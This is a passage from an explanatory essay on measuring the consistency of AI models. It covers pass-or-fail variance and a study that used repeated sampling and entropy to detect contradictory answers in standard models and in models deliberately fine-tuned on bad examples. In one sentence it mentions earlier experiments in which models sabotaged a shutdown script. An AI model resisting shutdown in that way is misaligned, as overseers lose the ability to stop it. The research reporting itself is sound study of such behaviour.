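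Pass-or-fail scores can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models over 23,392 episodes and found that the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The four models with the best results on long tasks also had the largest increases in variance, while the weaker ones failed more uniformly. Arithmetic could explain much of this difference. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A drop from 95% to 80% therefore more than triples the variance, while Mistral Nemo's drop from 53.5% to 8.1% cuts it by about 70%.

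### Contradictions in newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with a measure meant to exclude harmless variation. A model may give different answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. For example, earlier experiments had found models sabotaging a script that would shut them down, which looked like self-preservation, but the resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

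Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that they considered clear and either important or easy to judge, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the answers so that answers in different groups contradicted each other. The researchers measured the spread across groups by entropy, using natural logarithms. The entropy is zero if all 20 answers agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions.

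The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of only 0.06, and each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler, but was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

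Researchers use such fine-tuned models as stand-ins for AI systems with bad aims, but a high rate of harmful answers can't show whether a model has a stable aim or switches between incompatible roles. Repeated sampling can at least expose the switching. But two of the most inconsistent models had also become worse at mathematics, so general damage may explain part of their behaviour.

In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues changed the situation as well as the random choices. They asked each model 20 questions in three ways, for instance neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. Every standard model gave consistent answers to at least 17 of the 20 questions across all three versions. The fine-tuned models varied more, but most of that variation also appeared when the wording stayed the same, so the tips and threats didn't cause it.

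This is closer to a real perturbation test, but nearly all of the questions were about facts. A model that always denies that goldfish have three-second memories, whatever tip or threat comes with the question, is robust in the same sense as a printed encyclopedia, whose entry on goldfish is the same for every reader.
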